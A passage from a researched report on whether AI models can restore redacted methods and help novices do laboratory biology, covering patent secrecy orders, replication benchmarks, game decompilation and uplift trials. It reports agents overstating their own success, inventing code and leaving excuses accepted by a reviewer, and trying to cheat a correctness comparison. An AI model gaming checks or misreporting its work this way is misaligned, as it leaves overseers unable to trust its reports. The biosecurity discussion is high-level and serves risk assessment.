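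In August 2026, a federal judge in Delaware ruled on what the public may do with deposited seeds. Inari had obtained Corteva seeds from a public collection more than 200 times, and Corteva accused it of sending them abroad and using them to develop competing products. In *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc.*, Judge Murphy (2026) compared examining a deposit with reading a patent. Under the ruling, when a deposit is needed to complete a patent's disclosure, people may do whatever it takes to learn the missing information from it without fear of a lawsuit. Other uses remain subject to patents and contracts.

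The regulatory news service MLex (2026) explains that such reading could mean sequencing the DNA of one invention and growing another. The companies settled three days into the trial, before jurors could decide what Inari had done, so no verdict defined the limits of such reading (Law360, *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial*). *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement* (Martin, 2026) reports that Inari agreed to destroy the material from the collections and related material it had developed from it.

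A language model trained on the TC1507 application could have explained how the makers inserted the gene, but, like a human reader in 2004, it could not have worked out from the method where the DNA happened to land. That protection weakens once somebody publishes the plant's sequence, because a model can then read the location. For hazardous material, keeping a sample and its data private may therefore hold back a reader who uses a model, even where cutting the methods would not.

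### Secrecy orders

A patent office cannot redact a necessary step and still grant a valid patent, because the remaining text would not be enabling. A government that considers an invention too dangerous to publish therefore has to withhold the whole application. The United States did this during both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent.

Patent office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the relevant agency. The commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of that agency considers that publication would be "detrimental to national security", according to the USPTO's April notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The patent office then does not publish the application or grant the patent. The mildest type of order mainly prevents unlawful exports of technical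 data, while another requires the applicant to handle the application like any other classified document.

An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it a year at a time if the national interest still requires it. The applicant may ask for permission to disclose the invention or for an end to the order. But Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, considers these requests unlikely to succeed, because applicants may not know why the government chose their invention. Those who disclose it anyway risk a fine, prison and the loss of their patent rights.

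The latest official figures are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's counts.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | Orders rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
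| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its stated date, gives 102 new secrecy orders, 30 rescinded and 6,543 in effect for fiscal 2025. Those numbers are consistent with the official total for 2024, and *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives the same total, but neither source is official.

New orders almost tripled in 2024. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders, and orders for classified material rose from 8 to 103. The counts do not include reasons, so they are not evidence that agencies have begun to worry about readers with AI. The criteria are also secret. Nestor describes the only legible list, from 1971, which included chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

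Yearly renewal makes an agency reconsider each secrecy order, which would suit a hazard that changes with its readers' abilities, but agencies rarely lift the orders. In 2024 they lifted 40, fewer than one in 150 of those in force when the year began. A yearly review can release an invention once secrecy has become pointless, perhaps because any model can supply it, but it cannot recall a patent that looked harmless when the office published it.

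Nestor argues that secrecy orders have also become less effective since 2013, when a reform of patent law widened the exceptions for inventors who disclose their work before filing. An inventor may describe a device at a conference, apply for a patent within a year and only then receive an order. By then, the details may already have reached the people the order is meant to keep them from. Nestor would narrow those exceptions for inventions under secrecy orders and give inventors clearer warning of which subjects risk an order.

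For inventors without government contracts, the order also restrains their own speech, which Nestor thinks may violate the US constitution. They can claim compensation, but a congressional report in 1980 called that right "more illusory than real". Few challenge an order in court. An inventor who expects an order can avoid the patent office and either keep the method as a trade secret or post it online, where no patent examiner screens it first.

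## Whether models can restore what a text leaves out

Patent courts hear expert witnesses to decide whether a skilled reader could fill a gap in a text. AI researchers have started to test something similar directly, by giving models incomplete material and scoring what they produce. The results vary widely. AI agents fail to reproduce most machine-learning papers when they have only the text, yet hobbyists use the same kind of agent to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. The difference depends partly on how a model arrives at a missing detail and partly on whether it gets any confirmation that the detail is right.

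### Recall, inference and trial

The bakery that left the oven temperature out of its meringue recipe could lose the secret in three ways. A model may reproduce the temperature from another cookbook that printed it. It may infer the temperature from what it has learned about sugar, foam and drying, without having seen this recipe. Or someone may bake trays at different temperatures, with a model suggesting which to try next, until one comes out right.

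Cutting a detail does little if a model can recall it from training, but an editor can check for this before publication by searching the literature and asking a few models. If a model has to infer the detail, the reader gets a shortlist, so the cut still helps when the right answer is far down the list or a wrong answer would cause the reader serious problems. If the reader has to find the detail by trial, the cut adds the work of testing each guess.

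Suppose, with invented numbers, that each guess at a missing detail has a 20% chance of being right. If a computer can test each guess for pennies, a reader who tries 20 has about a 99% chance of success. If each test takes a month in a laboratory and the reader has time for only three, the chance is about 49%. These figures assume that the guesses are independent, but a model that misunderstands the method may make the same mistake 20 times.

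A reader needs far fewer attempts to restore several missing details if it can test each one separately. With five missing details, testing each alone takes 25 attempts on average. If the reader can test only the finished product, all five guesses must be right at once, which takes about 3,100 attempts on average.

### Details that are in print somewhere else

Outsiders rarely know all of a model's training data, so they struggle to tell recall from inference. Publication dates help, since a model cannot recall a paper that appeared after its training. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) took 100 well-known papers from 1990 to 2026 on machine learning and its uses in science. They blacked out individual results figures and gave agents an hour to recreate each one by running a version of the experiment.

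Every agent did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect that training data contain less about recent papers, which would mean that recall helped with the older ones. They also point out that recent experiments tend to need more computing power, which makes them harder for an agent to scale down to fit the hour. Their design cannot separate the two explanations. The agents also had internet access and could have looked up discussions of a famous paper while they worked.

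*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a different test for recall. The researchers gave agents anonymised code and data from published studies and asked them to identify the paper. The agents rarely could, so they had probably reproduced the findings from the materials rather than from memory, though a model might absorb part of a study without being able to name it. Because the agents had the original code, their success is little evidence of whether they could restore missing methods. The same test would still be useful in a study of redaction.

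The missing detail may also be in a related paper. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of how to recover knowledge that papers leave unstated, compares several systems for reproducing research. One of them, AutoReproduce, looks for implementation details in papers linked by citation to the one being reproduced. This is sensible because research groups tend to reuse their settings and may spell them out only once. A journal that cuts such a setting from a new paper cannot remove it from an older paper that the new one cites.

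### Reproducing papers from the text

Some machine-learning papers come with code and others don't, which makes the field a rough natural experiment on missing methods. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference. The task for each paper was to reproduce one published number within a set limit on computing time. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers released with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those missing the weights, and 15% of those missing the code.

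The drop from 41% to 15% cannot be attributed to withholding code alone, because the groups contain different papers, and authors who release no code may also describe their methods less carefully. The best agent failed on 59% of papers even when it had everything, so many failures have nothing to do with missing information. A low score for reproducing a paper from its text is therefore weak evidence that gaps in the text stopped the agent.

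One of the four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers with everything released and 4 of 33 without code. In the earlier notation, these rates correspond roughly to a p₂ of 41% and a p₁ of 12%. If the two groups of papers were otherwise alike, withholding the code would have prevented about 70% of this agent's successes, even though the papers still described their methods in full.

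The most common error, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was to implement the method without comparing any part of it with the numbers in the paper. Of those 63 runs, 38 were on papers without code. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually checked the rebuilt part against a published number before using much computing time on it. Failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average, so most of those agents had room to check more.

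The agents also judged their own work poorly. They reported success in 128 runs, but a separate model that audited the evidence found 73 successes across all runs. The auditor's verdicts agreed well with those of human graders. One agent reported 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and had 27. Someone relying on the agents' reports would have trusted many wrong reconstructions and rejected some correct ones.

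Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested stronger agents on 93 papers in 12 research areas, including antennas, optics, computational chemistry and robotics. The agents had to build and run simulations in the software that scientists in each field use. Experts had broken each task into dozens of criteria, and the graders reran every submission from scratch.

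The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, earned 59% of the credit on average but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers. There were 71 papers that none of the ten agents fully reproduced. On average, the agents earned more than 60% of the credit for building the model and for running it, but only 43% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. On one task about connecting an optical fibre to a chip, GPT-6-Astra received full credit for running the simulation but 42% for the evidence it produced.

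The benchmark measures faithfulness to a paper, which may not matter to someone trying to misuse a method, so it is hard to say what a score of 59% would mean for them. A procedure that falls short of the published performance may be good enough, but one with a fatal error is useless until somebody finds the error.

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) is more favourable to the models. It reports that agents can reproduce a paper's computational claims from its materials alone, using a workflow that records the evidence for each claim. This is consistent with the failures that Salunkhe and colleagues saw, since many of the agents in that study had not checked their work at all.

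Training also seems to improve a model's ability to fill in what a paper leaves vague. Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small open-weight model on their figure tasks and let it direct a larger coding model. The trained model outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, and on 60% of tasks from scientific papers outside its training. Better instructions alone did not close the gap. Scores for general-purpose agents may therefore understate what a specialised one can do.

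The size of that improvement is uncertain because graders disagree about what a good replication looks like. On tasks chosen because two automatic graders disagreed about them, two human experts' rankings correlated at only 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The main automatic grader's rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.19.

### Guessing who wrote an anonymous paper

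Many journals hide authors' names from reviewers, which is a kind of redaction. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave two open-weight models the titles and abstracts of papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. Each paper came with five possible authors, one of them real. The better model ranked the real author first 42% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

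Twenty graduate researchers did the same task with five papers each and were right 11% of the time, which is worse than random choice. Random choice would also have beaten them with two, three or four guesses per paper. The decoys were experts on related topics and may have looked like better matches than the real authors. The fourfold gap between the model and the humans therefore reflects the humans' poor performance as much as the model's good performance.

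The model could not test its guesses, so this is a fairly clean example of inference, though it had probably read earlier work by some of the candidates. Further attempts without new evidence did not improve accuracy. Combining the two models left it at 42%, because they tended to make the same errors, and having one model revise the other's answers lowered it to 35%.

The list of candidates made a large difference. The model was right 69% of the time when the decoys came from unrelated fields, but when the researchers gave it no list and asked it to name likely authors, its answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. A missing laboratory setting can resemble either case. If a field uses only five standard values, the reader can choose among them even if the paper doesn't list them, but if the authors invented an unusual step, the reader first has to think of it.

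### Proteins with most of the sequence hidden

Only one of these studies, *Structural Persistence Despite Sequence Redaction*, was designed to test redaction as biologists practise it. In this 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, described earlier, a model regenerated the predicted shapes of harmless knotted proteins with up to 85% of their sequence masked. The paper concludes that withholding part of a sequence may do little to stop advanced models from reconstructing dangerous proteins.

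That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. As noted earlier, a matching shape does not prove a matching function. The model may also have learned these proteins from public databases. If so, it recalled information it would not have had if the redacted sequences were unpublished. Repeating the test on harmless proteins discovered after the model was trained would show how much of the result holds without such recall.

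It would also help to know how often the model produces a similar structure when it sees none of the sequence. If it does nearly as well, the visible 15% contributed little, and the result mainly shows what the model can design on its own. Either way, the study concerns missing sequence data, which a protein model should be good at supplying. Its success doesn't show whether a model could supply a missing laboratory procedure.

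### Rebuilding games from finished programs

The most impressive reconstructions of 2026 come from hobbyists who wanted to play or modify old video games. Companies normally sell a game as machine code, which lacks most of the names, comments and structure that the programmers wrote. The hobbyists rebuild readable source code from it. On 15 October, decomp.dev, a website where they tracked this work, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator as saying that a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years. According to the administrator, AI with guidance and human review now speeds up the work so much that the collaboration has fallen apart. The administrator also complained of rushed versions that barely function.

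TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that hobbyists who decompile games often aim for source code that compiles into exactly the same bytes as the original. This gives an AI agent an unusually good test, which it can run repeatedly for hours without anybody grading its work. Many of the recent successes are only partly due to AI, because volunteers had already spent five or six years on those projects.

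*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a team that used AI agents to rebuild a popular shooting game, first without an automatic test of correctness and then with one. In the first month, three agents rebuilt code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed other parts, and the reviewer had accepted the excuses they left in their comments.

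The team then introduced an automatic comparison with the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the game was *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). The agents at first tried to cheat the comparison. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann estimated that the agents had processed 600 to 700 billion tokens, the fragments of words and code that models read and write.

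This was one project with no control group, and the team changed models and working methods along the way, so the test may not account for all of the improvement. But for weeks during the first month, experienced programmers mistakenly believed the reconstruction was accurate because the game ran. Someone following a reconstructed laboratory protocol could be misled by plausible output in the same way, and would have no original to compare it with.

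A finished game also differs from a redacted paper because it still contains everything the computer needs to run it, in a form that people find hard to read. For the same reason, a software patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. The corn in the earlier patent dispute resembles the games more closely than a redacted paper does, because anyone who bought the grain held the information that the application left out. The games are therefore strong evidence that models can translate hidden information into readable form, but much weaker evidence that they can supply information that is absent.

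### When cheap checks are not enough

These cases fit the earlier argument that models reconstruct best where a computer can quickly check whether a guess is right. The hobbyists had such a test for each function of a game, and under those conditions 25 attempts can achieve as much as 3,100. By the same reasoning, reconstruction should be weaker where each check requires a slow physical experiment. None of these studies tests that directly, because all of them took place on computers.

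*PAPERBENCHX* fits this pattern least well. Its agents could rerun their simulations automatically but still failed to reproduce most papers, probably because a simulator runs wrong designs as well as right ones. For an antenna, it reports how the agent's design would perform, but the agent has to work out whether that design is the one in the paper. A wrong answer is far less likely to pass a test that requires a byte-for-byte match. Average credit also varied widely by research area, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, although a computer could run every task.

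Agents also neglect checks that they could make, as in the 63 runs without any comparison. Salunkhe and colleagues mention another example from the benchmark MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild a program by observing what it does and can consult the original at any time. In 97.4% of runs, the agent submitted its answer before using half of its token budget. A person could probably correct some of this neglect by telling the agent to keep testing, so an editor should not count on it as a safeguard.

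A slow experiment protects an omitted detail only if the model is unlikely to get it right within the few attempts the reader can make. It offers no protection if the model can recall the detail, and little if the setting is so conventional that the first guess is usually right. Some physical checks, such as baking a tray of meringue, are also quick and cheap.

A redacted paper may let readers check their guesses about the missing procedure, because it usually still includes the results. If the work was computational, a reader can run each guess and compare the output with the published results. Removing the exact numbers along with the procedure would make guessing harder, but it would also leave honest readers with less to verify. For a laboratory method, the published result shows readers what success looks like, but they have to do the experiment before they can compare.

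### Direct evidence and analogy

None of these studies gave a model a laboratory paper whose method an editor had removed. The table compares what each study withheld with what it left available.

| Source | What was missing | What the model still had | How close to a redacted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salunkhe and colleagues | The authors' code, for a third of the papers | A full paper, including the number to reproduce | Fairly close, but the paper still described the method |
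| *PAPERBENCHX* | A working simulation | The paper, a task description and the right software | Fairly close, but the agents also had to operate difficult software |
| Falck and colleagues | One results figure | The method and the rest of the paper | Reversed, since the result was missing |
| Gloire and Mitra | The author's name | Title, abstract and five candidates | An analogy |
| *Structural Persistence Despite Sequence Redaction* | Up to 85% of a protein sequence | The rest of the sequence | A real kind of redaction, but of data |
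| Heumann | A game's source code | The complete finished program | A distant analogy |

The gaps in machine-learning papers also arise differently from redactions. Authors leave out what they forget or expect colleagues to know, and a model trained on thousands of similar papers may be able to supply it. An editor who wants to stop misuse would remove whatever is hardest to work out, so models should restore a well-chosen redaction less often than an ordinary omission. However, the benchmark agents had to write and run entire experiments, and an agent may fail at that even after filling in every missing detail correctly. These two differences bias the scores in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

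Only some studies used papers that the models could not have seen. Gloire and Mitra did, and *What Papers Don't Tell You* used only papers published after 2025. All the agents in *RECLAIM* are newer than the papers they worked on and may have been trained on the released code. That could have raised their scores on papers with code and made missing code seem more important than it was.

Comparisons with experts are rarer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* cites an older benchmark, PaperBench, in which the best agent scored 27% and human machine-learning experts scored 41% under comparable conditions. The papers in that benchmark dated from 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since. Salunkhe and colleagues also mention a long replication effort that succeeded with 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code. Those were different papers, so the figure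 cannot be compared directly with the agents' 15%. Without an expert comparison, we cannot tell whether an agent failed because it lacked skill or because the text did not contain enough information for anyone to succeed.

Most of these studies don't test the agent without the paper. If an agent produces the method equally well when told only the goal, it has not restored anything from the text. *NatureBench* (2026) describes two related benchmarks that contain parts of this comparison. FIRE-Bench asks agents to rediscover known findings from a broad research question, and AutoExperiment hides increasing amounts of a paper's code. AutoExperiment comes closest to measuring the effect of each further cut, but it uses only four papers.

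### A test with harmless methods

A single study could combine the harmless tests proposed earlier, using new recipes for glue, dye and egg-free meringue and small, equally harmless computer programs. The inventors would keep the recipes and programs unpublished until the test was over. A separate editor would choose the cuts and try to make the redacted version as hard to complete as possible, which no benchmark has done for a methods section.

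Different readers would then receive the full text, the redacted text, or only a statement of the goal. Some would be novices working alone, some novices with an open-weight model, and some experts. Nobody would see two versions of the same method. Half of the methods would come with an automatic test, and the other half would need a day or more of work in a kitchen or workshop for every attempt. If easy checking matters as much as the games suggest, a model should narrow the gap between readers of the redacted and full versions much more for methods with an automatic test than for the others.

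Researchers would need many participants, because the important differences may be small. A study would need about 165 independent attempts by each kind of reader to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 9%, as in the earlier table of invented readers, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing the computer programs on that scale would be practical, but the recipes would take more time and work, since somebody has to make each batch of glue and wait for it to dry.

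## Tacit knowledge and the step from text to laboratory

A beginner can fail even with a complete recipe. The bakery's meringue recipe may say to whisk the foam until it forms stiff peaks, but someone who has never seen stiff peaks may stop too early or whisk until the foam collapses. Biosecurity specialists have long argued that dangerous laboratory work is similar. If they are right, a model that restores every missing line of a redacted paper gives its reader only part of what the work requires. Since 2025, researchers have tested the specialists' claim by putting beginners in real laboratories, some with AI models and some without.

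### Skills that are hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named this sort of know-how "tacit knowledge" and said that we can know more than we can tell. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, Polanyi argued in 1966 that science advances through traditions, learned practices and unstated standards as well as explicit methods. The post also traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on local understanding that they often cannot fully put into words.

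The best-known evidence comes from the British sociologist Harry Collins. In the early 1970s several laboratories were trying to copy a new type of gas laser whose design was already in print. Collins interviewed the builders and reported in 1974 that nobody had succeeded from published papers alone, although they were trained physicists. Every laboratory with a working laser had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, and some laboratories with such contacts still failed.

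Builders who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length of an electrical lead right without realising that it mattered. Once someone did realise, a single sentence was enough to pass it on. Some knowledge is therefore tacit only because nobody has written it down yet, while other knowledge, such as a steady hand or an eye for a healthy cell culture, takes practice however good the description is. A language model can pass on the first kind as soon as it appears in print, but it can only coach people as they practise the second.

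### An old source of reassurance

Social scientists who studied past weapons programmes and amateur biology argued that public debate focused too much on access to information and materials and too little on skill. Living things react to how people handle them, so a protocol that works in one laboratory may fail in another. Because well-funded state programmes had struggled with such problems for years, a few people with a downloaded paper seemed unlikely to do better.

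In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera applies the argument to AI, saying that delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from a mentor at the bench and not by reading the entire internet. Revill and Jefferson take tacit knowledge seriously but warn that the barrier it poses can shrink, and that information and communications technology has already weakened parts of it. A video, for example, can show a novice baker what stiff peaks look like.

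### Can skill be put into words?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that biosecurity specialists should stop counting on tacit knowledge as a barrier at all. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that matters to a technical project and that people cannot easily articulate. They divide such a project into separate capabilities and argue that a model can give guidance on each in words. As a historical example, they describe a terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself demanding chemistry from the internet and solved unexpected problems along the way. They also report dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave what Brent and McKelvey judged to be accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. They conclude that safety assessments that rely on the skill barrier understate the risk.

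The argument is weakest on the step from written advice to laboratory work. Brent and McKelvey define knowledge as no longer tacit once somebody has expressed it, so a good written answer counts as removing the barrier even if a beginner could not act on it. The dialogues tested what the models wrote, and nobody tried to follow the advice in a laboratory. The terrorist was chosen as a case because he succeeded, and we do not know how many others tried and gave up. His case is some evidence that the barrier was always lower than specialists thought, but he had no AI model, so it does not show how much a model adds.

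Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their co-authors work at the biosecurity group SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only foundational skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. If so, it hardly matters whether the most refined skills can be put into words. This is expert judgement, though, and people who learned the basics long ago may have forgotten how hard the basics were to learn.

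*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) had already questioned the alarm about AI and biology. It reviewed the published tests of whether language models help people plan attacks. The first had students use models but had no comparison group. Two later tests, with 45 and 100 participants, included a group with only the internet and found no statistically significant advantage from the models. The paper adds that getting information is only an early step, and that an attack also requires specialist training, equipment, materials, testing and release. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

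Their evidence about information is out of date. By early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their point about the chain has held up better. When every link is necessary, raising one link's chance of success from 50% to 100% can at most double the chance of completing the chain, but improving a link that people manage only 1% of the time could multiply that chance many times over. The dispute with Brent and McKelvey is therefore about whether models help with the links that stop most people, which only trials with real people can settle.

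### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of uplift, which is how much more successful a person is with an AI model than with other available help. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

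All participants received four hours of training in using language models and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, using low-risk materials. For each task they received a goal but no protocol, so they had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn the equipment without help. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

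The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other measures favored the model group. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had the higher completion rate on 21. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling.

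The range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%.

Forecasters were also too optimistic about the beginners. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while forecasters with strong records, most of whom had no expertise in virology, predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists' error somewhat supports the suspicion that experts underestimate how hard basic laboratory work is for beginners, although only 17 virologists took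 part.

The averages hide large differences between people. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 18% of the internet group completed one of the two harder core tasks and 12% completed the other. If success at the two tasks were independent, about 2% would have completed both, but at least 6.6% did. A few participants were evidently far more able or more persistent than the rest. They matter more than the average when estimating hazard, because misuse does not require a typical person to succeed.

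### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Beginners may fail because they lack laboratory skill, or because a model has told them something false and they cannot tell, so a low success rate does not by itself prove that skill was the obstacle. Some of the trial's evidence does suggest that it was. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

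In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with a choice of materials and method that could be made entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their final attempt with both the right materials and the right method, and 12 people completed the task.

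About 21% of those who began the handwork with a sound plan succeeded on the original count, and 41% on the new count. The higher figure may overstate the participants' manual skill, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful in general. Even so, 27 of the group's 44 apparent failures of skill at this task, or about 60%, began with a wrong plan.

Those failures should be easier to fix than clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A complete published method could have prevented some of these mistakes without any model, by specifying what to use.

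*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a smaller trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had succeeded.

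If the model had made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still have appeared about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave advice when participants got stuck, which probably helped the internet group catch up. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the trial as a pilot and recommend that later trials focus on how people use the model instead of on reaching statistical significance. Their observations support this recommendation. In an early version that used voice and video, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from the model to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The text-only version that replaced it seemed to solve the problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

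### Large gains at the computer

The third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared 57 biology novices on eight sets of questions and computing tasks, all done at a desk rather than in a laboratory. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with models and working with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did programming tasks under one of these two conditions, with up to 13 hours for the longest task.

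Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the question sets, the study could also compare the novices with models to experts who had the internet but no models, and the novices beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, which favoured the novices somewhat. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

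*Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter article, puts the underlying accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, which would mean that the large multiple started from a low baseline and that assisted novices still got most answers wrong. The improvement is still much clearer than anything in the laboratory trials.

| Trial | Participants | Measure | With a model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
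| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks | All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices, two attempts | Whole procedure, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices, up to 13 hours a task | Accuracy on computer tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy | Baseline |

Differences between the tasks explain the contrast in at least two ways. The age of the models does not explain it, since all three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. First, an expert has already worded a test question clearly and in technical language, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Hong and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the gap. Second, a laboratory procedure has many steps in a row, and a mistake in one may make the whole procedure fail.

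The contrast also has limits. Eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory work, and someone with a serious purpose might spend years on it. The participants were paid volunteers who could not study at home. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Those choices made the work easier than a real attempt would be, and nobody knows whether they outweigh the short duration.

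### Newer models and trained scientists

By November 2026 nobody seems to have published a repeat of the large trial with current models. In a METR post, one of the trial's organisers explains why this takes so long. The study cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The organiser proposes a new trial every six months, with cheaper tests in between.

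After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of a group with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve little weight because they came before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures had started with bad advice, and because the same people had been wrong in the opposite direction a few months earlier.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested newer models directly by giving AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. Knowing what to try next is a form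 of tacit knowledge that does not involve manual skill, and current models appear to be weak at it. However, the criteria came from what each laboratory actually did, and a different choice might also have worked.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) tests models on 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory results, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. These results are closer to what a struggling beginner would photograph and ask about than the polished figures in most older tests. Better scores would make it more plausible that a model could coach a beginner, but they would not show that the beginner could act on the advice.

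Evidence about trained scientists is even more limited, although they may be the people a model helps most, because they can ask precise questions, spot a wrong answer and carry out a right one. Anthropic has reported that biologists with doctorates wrote markedly better plans with its models than with the internet alone, but these were written exercises. No public randomised trial appears to have compared trained scientists' laboratory work with and without a model. METR wants such trials to begin but says they will be harder, since expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

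Working scientists' experience offers indirect evidence of how well models can coach laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. If models were already good at coaching people through experiments, these researchers should have been the first to notice. But skilled scientists need less coaching than novices, so models could help novices a lot even if they help scientists only a little.

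### Laboratories that need no hands

A person who lacks laboratory skill can also have someone else, or a machine, do the work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) identifies this as the important untested case. A novice would design an experiment with a model and have trained staff or robots carry it out at a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments ordered over the internet. The obstacles that Hong and colleagues observed at the bench would then largely disappear, and the large gains at the computer would carry over directly to laboratory work.

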